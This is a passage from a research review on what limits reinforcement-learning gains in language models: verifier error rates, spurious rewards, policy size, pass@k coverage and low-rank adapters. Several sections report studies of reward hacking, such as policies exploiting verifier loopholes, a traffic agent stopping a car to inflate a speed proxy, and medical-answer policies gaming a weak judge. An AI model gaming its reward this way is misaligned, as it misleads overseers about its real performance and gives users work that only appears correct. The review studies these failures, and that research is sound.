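J is a still poorer guide when the errors are systematic. For example, a verifier might pass any answer with a certain feature. Of 100 answers, 20 are right and 80 are wrong, and 10 of the wrong ones have the feature. If the verifier marks the other 90 answers correctly, its false positive rate is 12.5%, it has no false negatives, and J is 0.875. Random errors at that rate would hardly matter. But here the policy can earn full reward by giving every answer the feature, which may be much easier than learning to solve the problems. If the policy does so without getting better at solving them, the verifier will pass all of its wrong answers.

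Egashira and colleagues produced errors of both kinds in a controlled setting, where they trained two policies, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors and systematic false negatives, even extreme ones, mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

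Systematic false positives often lowered final performance. One verifier accepted answers that were only roughly correct. By about step 50, the policy earned a reward for nearly every answer, so the advantages vanished and accuracy stopped rising. Two other verifiers each accepted any answer with a particular stylistic feature. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when that feature accompanied sound reasoning, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. It collapsed to 0.6% when the feature accompanied a habit that replaced the calculation.

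Egashira and colleagues relate these outcomes to two quantities that they measured before training: how often the feature appears in the base policy's answers, and the average true advantage of the answers that have it. Common features with a negative average led to collapse, while those with a positive average led to a plateau. Training on the other answers made rare features with a negative average rarer still, and the error did no harm. Rare features with a positive average spread along with the right answers and also caused a plateau.

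The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed the policies. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of accepted approximate answers to one side of the true value, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the policies ended up worse. They probably learned from the narrower range to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

There is good evidence that exploitable errors in the reward cap the gain. More training against the same verifier doesn't help, because the policy already gets nearly all the available reward. Random errors cap the gain only when the budget is limited or there is a KL penalty.

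Gupta and Joshi point out that a policy cannot exploit an error if it is too weak to produce the conditions for it. A verifier that looks safe with a small policy may therefore fail with a larger one. But a weak policy isn't always safer. Gupta and Joshi also report that policies exploited errors most readily when honest reward was scarce, as it is for a policy that can rarely solve the task. Chance also affects whether a run fails. In experiments by Li, Wu and Liu that Gupta and Joshi review, 5 of 10 otherwise similar runs collapsed when trained against a model acting as judge, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

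### Mistakes in working verifiers

The errors in these experiments were mostly artificial. Real verifiers' errors depend on what they check. Programs that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. According to figures Gupta and Joshi collected, one such program had a false negative rate of 10.4% on MATH-500 and no false positives, which gives J = 0.90. A language model judging the same kind of answers had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, which gives J = 0.50. Test suites for code tend to err by passing incorrect programs.

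The best evidence on test suites comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five used about a hundred automatically generated tests per task, with everything else the same. On new tasks scored with the larger suite, the policies trained on the larger suite finished only 0.20 points ahead, and the data made an advantage above 0.75 points unlikely.

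The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that about half were wrong, while the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests or other artefacts. The share of false positives was as high in the first training steps as later, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The policy seems to have earned rewards for errors it already made, without learning to make them more often.

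This is evidence against the premise that a better reward raises the limit on performance, at least for small policies and short runs. The gaps in the tests were systematic, but the policies did not exploit them. Two other models of 1 and 1.3 billion parameters gave broadly similar results. A much stronger policy, or one trained for much longer, might behave differently.

Language models used as judges have produced larger differences. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how often such judges correctly decide whether an answer matches a reference, then used four of them to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than it was before training, while those with 92% or more improved it.

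No judge fell between 81% and 92%, so the experiment can't locate a threshold. The harm is still hard to reconcile with the theory of random errors. Half of the answers in the test are right, so an accuracy of 81% implies J = 0.62, and even the weakest judge, at 61%, has J = 0.22. Under that theory, both judges should have improved the policy slowly. Lv and colleagues obtained large gains at J = 0.2. Perhaps the judges' errors were systematic, or occurred at a different rate on the policy's own answers. The policies also differed. Yan and colleagues started from a model that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions, so its performance had further to fall.

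Plesner and colleagues found a similar contrast in programming, where they replaced the tests with a model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 of clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it reached 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern of over-optimisation with learned reward models. Each result comes from a single run, and the two judges differed in more than their error rate.

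The smaller judge was Qwen3-4B, which scored 92% in *VerifyBench* and improved the policy there. Comparing an answer with a reference is evidently easier for it than predicting what a program will do. A judge's accuracy on one task is weak evidence of its value as a reward on another.

A verifier's accuracy can also change with the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite tests, done outside RL, of a judge that had no reference answer. As the models producing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the judge caught fell from 68% to 17%, because stronger models make more convincing mistakes. If the same happens during training, a larger policy will make some verifiers less accurate.

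### Gains from random rewards

The results in *Spurious Rewards*, which Gupta and Joshi review, seem to contradict the theory. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards that were unrelated to its answers, so J was 0 and accuracy should not have improved. Yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

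Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how much each update can change a word's probability. The limit is proportional to the word's current probability. If an update may raise a probability by at most 20%, a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, whereas a word at 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards can therefore strengthen the model's existing habits. One of Qwen2.5-Math's habits is reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help it with mathematics.

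*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers the alternative explanation that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a new benchmark that the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

Chen and colleagues, in *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, calculate that the clipping effect is too small to account for the gains. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and think the gains depend on how strong the model is to begin with. Gupta and Joshi regard the dispute as open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. More than one explanation could be true. For instance, if a model has memorised the problems, any change that helps it recall the answers would look like better reasoning.

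Whatever the cause, a gain on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the reward was informative. Experiments with wrong answer keys point the same way. Zhu and Kang, also in the review, replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Doing this for 10% of questions cost 1.5 points on average over five mathematics benchmarks, and doing it for all of them cost only 9.8. (About 16% of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right.)

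These doubts apply to most of the field, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. The apparent tolerance of random errors may be partly specific to Qwen models. When Lv and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, training collapsed with 30% of the questions reversed, although J was still 0.4.

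## Experiments on the size and starting ability of the policy

To find out what limits the policy itself, experimenters need a reward with very few errors. Mathematics problems come close to providing this, because the programs that check final answers rarely reward wrong ones. If performance on these problems still levels off, reward errors are unlikely to be the main cause.

Gao and colleagues (2022) trained two policies against a learned reward, and the larger one started with a higher score but gained less. Studies with checkable rewards cover a wider range of policy sizes, and in two of them the larger policies usually gained more as well as starting higher.

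### Different ceilings with the same model and checker

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to train models on reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Most of their runs used an 8-billion-parameter model. They fitted the saturating curve described earlier, with ceiling A, midpoint C_mid and steepness B.

Two of these runs differed in how long an answer could be. With a limit of about 14,000 tokens (word fragments), the fit gave A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, it gave A = 0.645, B = 1.89 and C_mid = 11,272. Assuming that both runs start from a pass rate of 25%, the curves imply:

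| GPU-hours | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 57.4% | 38.6% |
| 16,000 | 60.0% | 51.1% |
| 37,000 | 60.8% | 60.7% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.9% |

The run with longer answers is 19 points behind the other run at 8,000 hours and overtakes it only after about 37,000. Their ceilings differ by 3.5 points, which is more than the 2-point margin of error that Khatri and colleagues estimated by repeating one run three times. The ceiling rose in this comparison even though the reward and the size of the policy stayed the same.

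Numerical precision had a larger effect. In these systems, some processors generate the answers while others compute the updates. The two groups run slightly different code, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Each token is weighted by the ratio of these probabilities, so small mismatches can distort the update. Computing the final layer at higher precision reduced the mismatch, which explains the rise in the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 mentioned earlier. A developer who saw the first run level off at 52% could easily have blamed the model or the answer checker.

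How much the fix helped depended on the rest of the training method. The final recipe of Khatri and colleagues included several other improvements, and removing the fix from it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. The fix still helped a larger model.

That larger model was Llama 4 Scout, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only part of its network, about 17 billion parameters. With the same checker, this more capable policy had a fitted ceiling of 0.710, compared with 0.645 for the longest run of the 8-billion-parameter model, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

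The comparison can't show that size was the cause, because Scout also had different pretraining and a different architecture. Its higher ceiling may also partly reflect a higher starting point. The 6.5-point difference is smaller than the 9 points the precision fix added to the earlier recipe.

### Sixty-three models from one to the next size

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, made a cleaner comparison of sizes. They used GRPO to train 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They then measured the error rate L, the share of 500 held-out problems that a policy answered wrongly. For a policy with N parameters, they found that

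log L = −k(N) log X + E(N)

where X is the amount of compute or training data and E(N) is a constant for each size. The coefficient k(N) measures how efficiently a policy learns. Multiplying the compute by 10 multiplies the error rate by 10^(−k). The efficiency grows with size but approaches a limit:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N0/N)

N0 is the size at which k reaches half its maximum. For models without instruction tuning, one fit to compute gave K_max = 0.135 and N0 = 13.1 billion parameters. These values imply the following efficiencies, shown here next to the error rates that Tan and colleagues measured after training:

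| Parameters | k | Fall in error rate from 10 times the compute | Error rate after RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% | 94.2% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 71.5% |
| 14 billion | 0.070 | 15% | 60.5% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 49.4% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 43.6% |

The falls are proportional, so a 10% fall takes an error rate of 80% to 72%. Larger policies learned faster and performed better at the end of training, but with diminishing returns. The formula implies that a model with 720 billion parameters would cut its error rate by 26% for each tenfold increase in compute, only slightly more than the 72-billion-parameter model. That prediction goes well beyond the data, because the largest model Tan and colleagues trained had 72 billion parameters.

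A smaller model can be the better choice when compute is limited. The 32-billion-parameter policy initially outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one at equal compute, because each training step used less compute and it could take more steps.

Tan and colleagues also fitted a second formula, which separates the error that RL can remove from the error that remains however long a policy trains. The formula's estimate of the largest possible gain from RL is 7 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter policy, 19 points for 7 billion, 25 for 14 billion, 33 for 32 billion and 31 for 72 billion. These estimates are rough, since they come from the first 30% of training, and Tan and colleagues say the data do not determine several parts of the formula.

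Still, the pattern is nearly the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the problems are hard. A small policy fails most of them on every attempt, so many groups of answers contain no success and produce no update. A larger policy succeeds often enough to learn but still has plenty of room to improve. If the problems were much easier, the largest policies would presumably gain least because they would have little room left.

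### Size and starting ability in the same study

The Qwen models were meant to differ only in parameter count, but the larger ones also start with more ability. Two further comparisons by Tan and colleagues help separate the effects of size and starting ability.

After RL, the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 67.8%, compared with 71.5% for the version without instruction tuning. At 72 billion parameters, the rates were 43.2% and 43.6%, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs. Instruction tuning before RL therefore had a lasting effect on the smaller model and almost none on the largest. Doubling the size of the 7-billion-parameter model lowered the error rate by 11 to 12 points, more than instruction tuning did.

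Tan and colleagues also compared model families by training four Llama 3 models with the same procedure, and the same formulas fitted the results well. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model finished with an error rate of 55.0%, about the same as the 55.9% of the instruction-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Llama's fivefold advantage in size therefore roughly offset whatever the Qwen model had gained from its pretraining. Part of that gain may not be reasoning ability, because Qwen's pretraining included a lot of mathematics and, as described earlier, some Qwen models had memorised well-known test problems.

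These comparisons suggest that parameter count is a poor measure of policy capacity across model families. Within a family, it is a useful measure mainly because it correlates with starting ability.

### How often training reaches the plateau

The first formula from Tan and colleagues sets no limit on improvement short of zero error, whereas the curve from Khatri and colleagues always levels off at a ceiling. Over a short run the two can look almost the same, which makes it hard to tell whether a run has really stopped improving.

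Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested this with two runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics and some programming. They fitted the saturating curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 training steps. Both fitted closely, with an average R² above 0.99. They then continued each run to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

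The run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included programming levelled off. The saturating curve predicted the second run's later scores better than the straight line did on several benchmarks and on average. Predictions were less reliable for programming and planning tasks than for mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the plateau usually appears only late in training, at budgets that most experiments never reach. Much of the evidence about what limits RL may therefore come from runs that ended before the plateau.

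A steady rise in pass rate so far is weak evidence that more training will keep helping. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to most of the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%. The pass rate levelled off near 65%, which their saturating curve had predicted accurately from the same data.

### Three policies and four reward schemes

Mathematics problems usually need only one answer. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, studied a longer task, in which a policy plans a trip by searching for flights, hotels and restaurants. A successful plan has to satisfy every commonsense rule and every requirement in the request, such as a budget. They trained Qwen2.5 policies of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO and four reward schemes:

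- *Partial credit* adds up scores for individual requirements, whole categories of requirements and complete success.
- *Category credit* rewards whole categories and complete success.
- *Success only* gives a reward when the plan satisfies everything.
- *Staged credit* begins with partial credit and moves to success only during training.

The success rates on 1,000 test requests were:

| Parameters | Before RL | Partial credit | Category credit | Success only | Staged credit |
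| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

Policy size affected the results far more than the choice of scheme. Increasing the size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters added 22 to 30 points, while the choice of scheme changed the result by at most 6 points at any size. The larger policies also gained more over their starting scores. With the best scheme for each, the smallest policy closed 30% of the gap between its starting score and a perfect score, and the largest closed 54%.

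The best scheme seemed to depend on policy size. Staged credit scored highest for the two smaller policies and lowest for the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that small policies need more guidance early on, while stronger ones can learn from partial credit throughout. With 1,000 test requests, each score has a sampling error of about ±3 points, so the exact rankings are uncertain.

All four reward schemes in this experiment used the same rule-based checks, so they differed in how they credited partial success but not in how often they were wrong. The experiment therefore does not test whether a more accurate reward is better than a larger policy. Its result fits the premise that policy capacity becomes the limit once the reward is accurate.

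It also gives a rough idea of the compute required. Training the 7-billion-parameter policy took 368 GPU-hours, compared with 164 for the smallest policy under a comparable method. More elaborate exploration took 195 GPU-hours and raised the smallest policy's success rate from 30.1% to 37.5%, but it lowered the largest policy's rate from 62.8% to about 58%. For this task, using a larger policy slightly more than doubled the training compute but improved the success rate much more than elaborate exploration did, although a larger policy also takes more compute to use afterwards.

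A reward can be accurate for its own task but a poor proxy for general ability. On seven question-answering benchmarks unrelated to travel, the largest policy averaged 41.9% before RL. Training with partial credit, the best reward scheme for travel planning, lowered this average to 36.7%, while training with category credit raised it to 42.9%.

### What the policy has to know before RL

The starting scores in that experiment were measured after Wu and colleagues had trained each model to imitate 1,198 successful plans from a much stronger model. They did this because the original models solved only 0%, 0% and 0.1% of the travel requests, so GRPO with a success-only reward would have had almost nothing to learn from.

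The difficulty of the training requests had a similar effect. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests reached 49.9%. With only easy requests, it reached 45.3%. With only hard requests, it reached 25.9% because successful plans were too rare. The reward scheme and the number of requests were the same in each case. Starting ability is therefore best understood relative to the difficulty of the training problems, and a developer can sometimes make up for a weak starting policy by adding easier problems.

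### Whether RL extends the base policy's abilities

If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, then the base policy sets a limit that no reward can lift. Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for this view with a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that a policy solves with probability p on each attempt,

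pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure shows how many problems the policy can solve at all, given many attempts.

Accuracy can improve while coverage falls. Suppose a base policy solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base policy almost always solves both, while the trained policy has only a 23% chance of solving the second. Pass@256 therefore falls from almost 100% to 61%.

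*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when given a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. The base models also assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that those solutions did not originate in training with reinforcement learning.

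A model can reach the right answer to a math problem through wrong reasoning, and with hundreds of attempts, lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME problems, the base model had done so for 5 of 6, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the base model's score, though the samples are small.

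Yue and colleagues found that *distillation*, in which a model learns from the solutions of a stronger one, did extend coverage. Wu and colleagues also used distillation when their models could not solve the travel requests. If a policy almost never succeeds, showing it successful examples may help more than improving the reward.

#### The reply from longer training

*ProRL*, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, reported the opposite result. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and found solution strategies beyond those of the base model. The training used a KL penalty, periodic resets of the policy and measures to keep its answers varied. On some benchmarks, the small model rivalled much larger ones.

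Short training could explain part of the disagreement. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps, while the longest run by Khatri and colleagues took 7,400. But training length doesn't explain all of it, because Yue and colleagues also found that coverage shrank as training went on. The variety of tasks and the measures to keep answers varied may have mattered as much as the extra steps.

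In another reply, Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that RL makes correct reasoning more likely and lucky guesses less likely, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. Counting a problem as solved only when the reasoning is also correct can therefore change which model seems to have the wider coverage. Manual checks by Yue and colleagues weaken this reply for the problems they examined, but the checks covered only a few dozen cases.

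#### Where the dispute stands

The most recent evidence supports both sides. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on mathematics and compared their pass@1,024 (the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts) before and after training. Accuracy usually rose while pass@1,024 fell, especially in mathematics, as Yue and colleagues had found. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, the Qwen model's accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark.

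These results depend mostly on problems with very low success rates. If a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training lowers the success rate to one in 10,000, that chance drops to 10%, and if training raises the rate to one in 100, success is nearly certain. Accuracy barely changes in either case. Coverage can therefore increase where the base policy succeeds very rarely and decrease where it already has many ways to succeed.

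With a perfect verifier, the closed-form optimum makes right answers more likely on every prompt that the base policy can sometimes solve, so it doesn't explain why coverage falls. Coverage probably falls because different prompts share parameters. Cheng and colleagues analyse a simplified policy that first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes this policy favour strategies that work on the training problems, and the preference spreads to similar problems, which helps if they need the same strategy and hurts if they need a different one.

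The Qwen model used fewer strategies per question after training. The average fell from 3.24 to 2.66 on a set of 240 questions, with 16 answers per question before and after training. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 answers. These strategies were not necessarily new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

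Strengthening rare strategies can also widen coverage, so wider coverage is not evidence of new abilities. Narrower coverage doesn't prove that the base policy sets a fixed limit. For a developer, whether the abilities are new may matter less than how often the base policy succeeds, since raising a success rate from one in 1,000 to one in two is valuable even if the base policy could already produce the solutions.

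### How little each reward teaches

Policy capacity can also mean the number of parameters trained. If this number limited performance, training more of the network should produce better policies. Estimates of how much information the reward carries suggest that RL needs to train very few parameters.

A reward that marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. It carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If a policy succeeds 1% of the time, the average reward carries about 0.08 bits, because failure is almost certain in advance. If the policy never succeeds, the reward carries no information. A policy that starts out weak can therefore learn less from each answer. Errors in the reward also reduce what it can learn. When half the answers are right, a verifier that randomly reverses 20% of its marks conveys only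 0.28 bits about whether an answer is right.

The philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information RL and pretraining provide per token in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). For most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits. In RL, a model may generate more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it receives a single bit, or a million for long tasks. By this estimate, RL provides tens of thousands to millions of times less information per token.

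These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Some bits are far more useful than others. For example, knowing whether a proof is correct is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Scores for partial success can also carry more than one bit. The estimate suggests that RL mostly selects among abilities already provided by pretraining, but it doesn't show that RL is ineffective.

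### Very small adapters

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested whether the number of trainable parameters matters. The AI company used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that freezes the original network and trains a small addition to it, called an *adapter*. For each weight matrix W, the tuned network uses

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a constant, and B and A are two thin matrices that contain the only trainable parameters. Their shared inner dimension is the *rank*. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 1 adjusts only 8,192.

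The company trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. Even a rank-1 adapter, with about 3 million parameters (less than 0.04% of the network), reached the same peak performance as full training, within the noise of RL. On a larger and harder set of problems, Qwen3-8B also learned at almost the same pace with adapters of different sizes as with full training.

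So few parameters were enough because the rewards carried little information. One of the Llama runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. At one bit per answer, the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits, and the smallest adapter had nearly ten times that many parameters. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could also reproduce the results of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained on about 5.3 million answers, but it did not test this.

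Low-rank adapters did run out of capacity in supervised training, where the model imitates example texts and every token provides information. They fell behind full training as the amount of data grew. This makes the RL result more convincing, because the experiments could detect a shortage of trainable parameters. Adapters on only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, did worse than adapters on the other main layers, even with a similar number of parameters.

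Networks tuned with LoRA and with full fine-tuning can have equal scores and still differ. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. Two policies that score equally on mathematics could therefore perform differently on other tasks. The RL experiments with adapters covered only mathematics and models with about 8 billion parameters.

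Within that range, the number of trainable parameters is not the bottleneck, which helps explain why larger policies do better under an accurate reward. If 3 million adjustable parameters are enough for an 8-billion-parameter model, a larger model's advantage probably comes from what the frozen network already contains, not from having more parameters for RL to adjust. The larger network may have more knowledge, more useful strategies and a higher chance of producing a good answer to reward.

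## Experiments that vary the reward and the policy together

With an accurate reward, larger policies usually perform better and often gain more from RL. With a faulty reward, a more capable policy might find the loopholes more easily, or it might have so many good outputs to begin with that the loopholes matter less. Experiments that change both the reward and the policy can show which effect is stronger. A few also give some idea of what a developer would gain by spending on the reward or on the policy.

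### Larger agents that exploited faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to control simulated traffic, respond to an epidemic, give insulin to a diabetic patient and play the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards for these tasks and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. True reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

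In one case, a car waits on a ramp to join a motorway. The goal is to keep the average journey time short, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose there are ten cars, and merging slows them all to 50 km/h. If the car on the ramp stops instead, the other nine can drive at 60 km/h, and the average speed of all ten is 54 km/h. The proxy therefore favours stopping the car, although its passengers never arrive. Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car.

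Other increases in capability had similar effects. Giving the traffic agents finer control over acceleration lowered true reward even though the network stayed the same size. In Riverraid, longer training against one of the proxies first raised true reward and then lowered it. Most of the proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, so a positive correlation did not guarantee that a proxy was safe to optimize.

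In the other four cases, true reward did not fall as the networks got larger. For example, one Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points.

These results seem to conflict with the 2022 comparison by Gao and colleagues, in which the larger of two language models was no more prone to exploit its reward than the smaller one. Pretraining may explain the difference. Pan and colleagues trained their agents from scratch, so extra parameters mainly made them better at optimising, whereas a larger pretrained language model also starts with better outputs.

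### Smaller gains for larger policies

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained language models with 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters against fixed reward models. They measured the average gain on mathematics problems (MATH), programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the gain fell from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. They suggest that inaccurate rewards may be the cause.

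Larger policies could also have gained less because they had less room to improve. The smallest policy started with an average of 32.3% on the three tests, so its gain of 4.4 points closed 6.5% of the distance to a perfect score. The largest policy's gain of 1.9 points would have closed the same share if it had started at about 71%. Hou and colleagues report starting scores only for the smallest policy, but 71% would have been exceptionally high for a model of that time. The shorter distance to a perfect score therefore probably explains only part of the decline in gains. The questions that a strong policy still gets wrong are also likely to be the hardest, which would reduce its gain further.

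Enlarging the reward model to 200 billion parameters did not remove the decline. By contrast, Tan and colleagues found that when a program checked the answers, larger policies mostly gained more than smaller ones. This suggests that the learned reward is the bottleneck, but the two studies used different models and problems. A cleaner test would train the same policies on the same problems, once with a reward model and once with an answer checker.

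In the same study, a larger reward model increased the gains of a 9-billion-parameter policy, which started with an average of 50.7 on five tests. With PPO and four sampled answers per prompt, a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised the average to 52.3, a gain of 1.6 points, and a 32-billion-parameter one raised it to 53.5, a gain of 2.8 points. With 16 answers per prompt, the averages were 53.0 and 53.6, so extra sampling roughly halved the gap between the two reward models.

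These differences are small and did not extend to every task. On AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness in Chinese, the smaller reward model trained the better policy. Hou and colleagues think the larger one may have learned the noise in the preference data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained one 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and found a clearer benefit on open-ended chat. The largest reward model gave the best results, while the policy trained against the smallest raised its scores mainly by writing longer answers.

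*It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) varied the quality of both models while keeping their size fixed. It used different amounts of training data to make ten policies and ten reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter model, then ran RL on the pairings. Improving either the policy or the reward model helped at first, but beyond a certain quality it brought no further benefit.

The reward model's errors on the policies' own answers may explain this plateau. When people compared answers from two of the policies, they disagreed with the best reward model on 35% to 40% of the pairs, although it did well on its usual test set. Lu and colleagues trained a better policy with the same two models by removing the prompts that led to these disagreements.

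### The same flawed reward at several sizes

A very bad reward can make RL harmful at every policy size. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The crudest reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. A second also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added keywords about the contents of the image.

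A much larger model then judged the responses. The shares that it classed as *reward hacking*, meaning that they exploited the reward without doing the task properly, were:

| Policy parameters | Form only | Answer keywords | Answer and image keywords |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

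Both a larger policy and the answer check reduced the rate. Adding image keywords to the reward raised the rate again at every policy size, because a policy could mention the right objects without using the image properly. Adding information to the reward was therefore not enough to improve it.

The change in quality during RL follows a different pattern from the final rate. Under the form-only reward, quality on a ten-point scale fell by 0.98 for the smallest policy and by 0.64 for the largest, and more than half of the largest policy's responses got worse. With the answer check, quality rose at every size, but the gains showed no clear trend from smallest to largest: 0.21, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.22 points.

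This strongly supports the premise that a larger policy does not lift the cap on gains from RL, at least when the reward is this bad. A developer with the 32-billion-parameter model and the form-only reward would have done better without RL. In absolute terms, however, the largest policy under the worst reward still had a lower reward hacking rate than the smallest policy under the best reward (18.3% against 25.5%).

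A milder flaw produced a similar split. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical questions, using a language model as a verifier to check each answer against a list of criteria. They compared a weak verifier, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of the criteria, with a strong one that agreed on 92%.

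The measure of exploitation was the share of newly credited criteria on which the whole panel rejected the policy's credit. For a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the independent medical test, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and kept nearly all of its gain.

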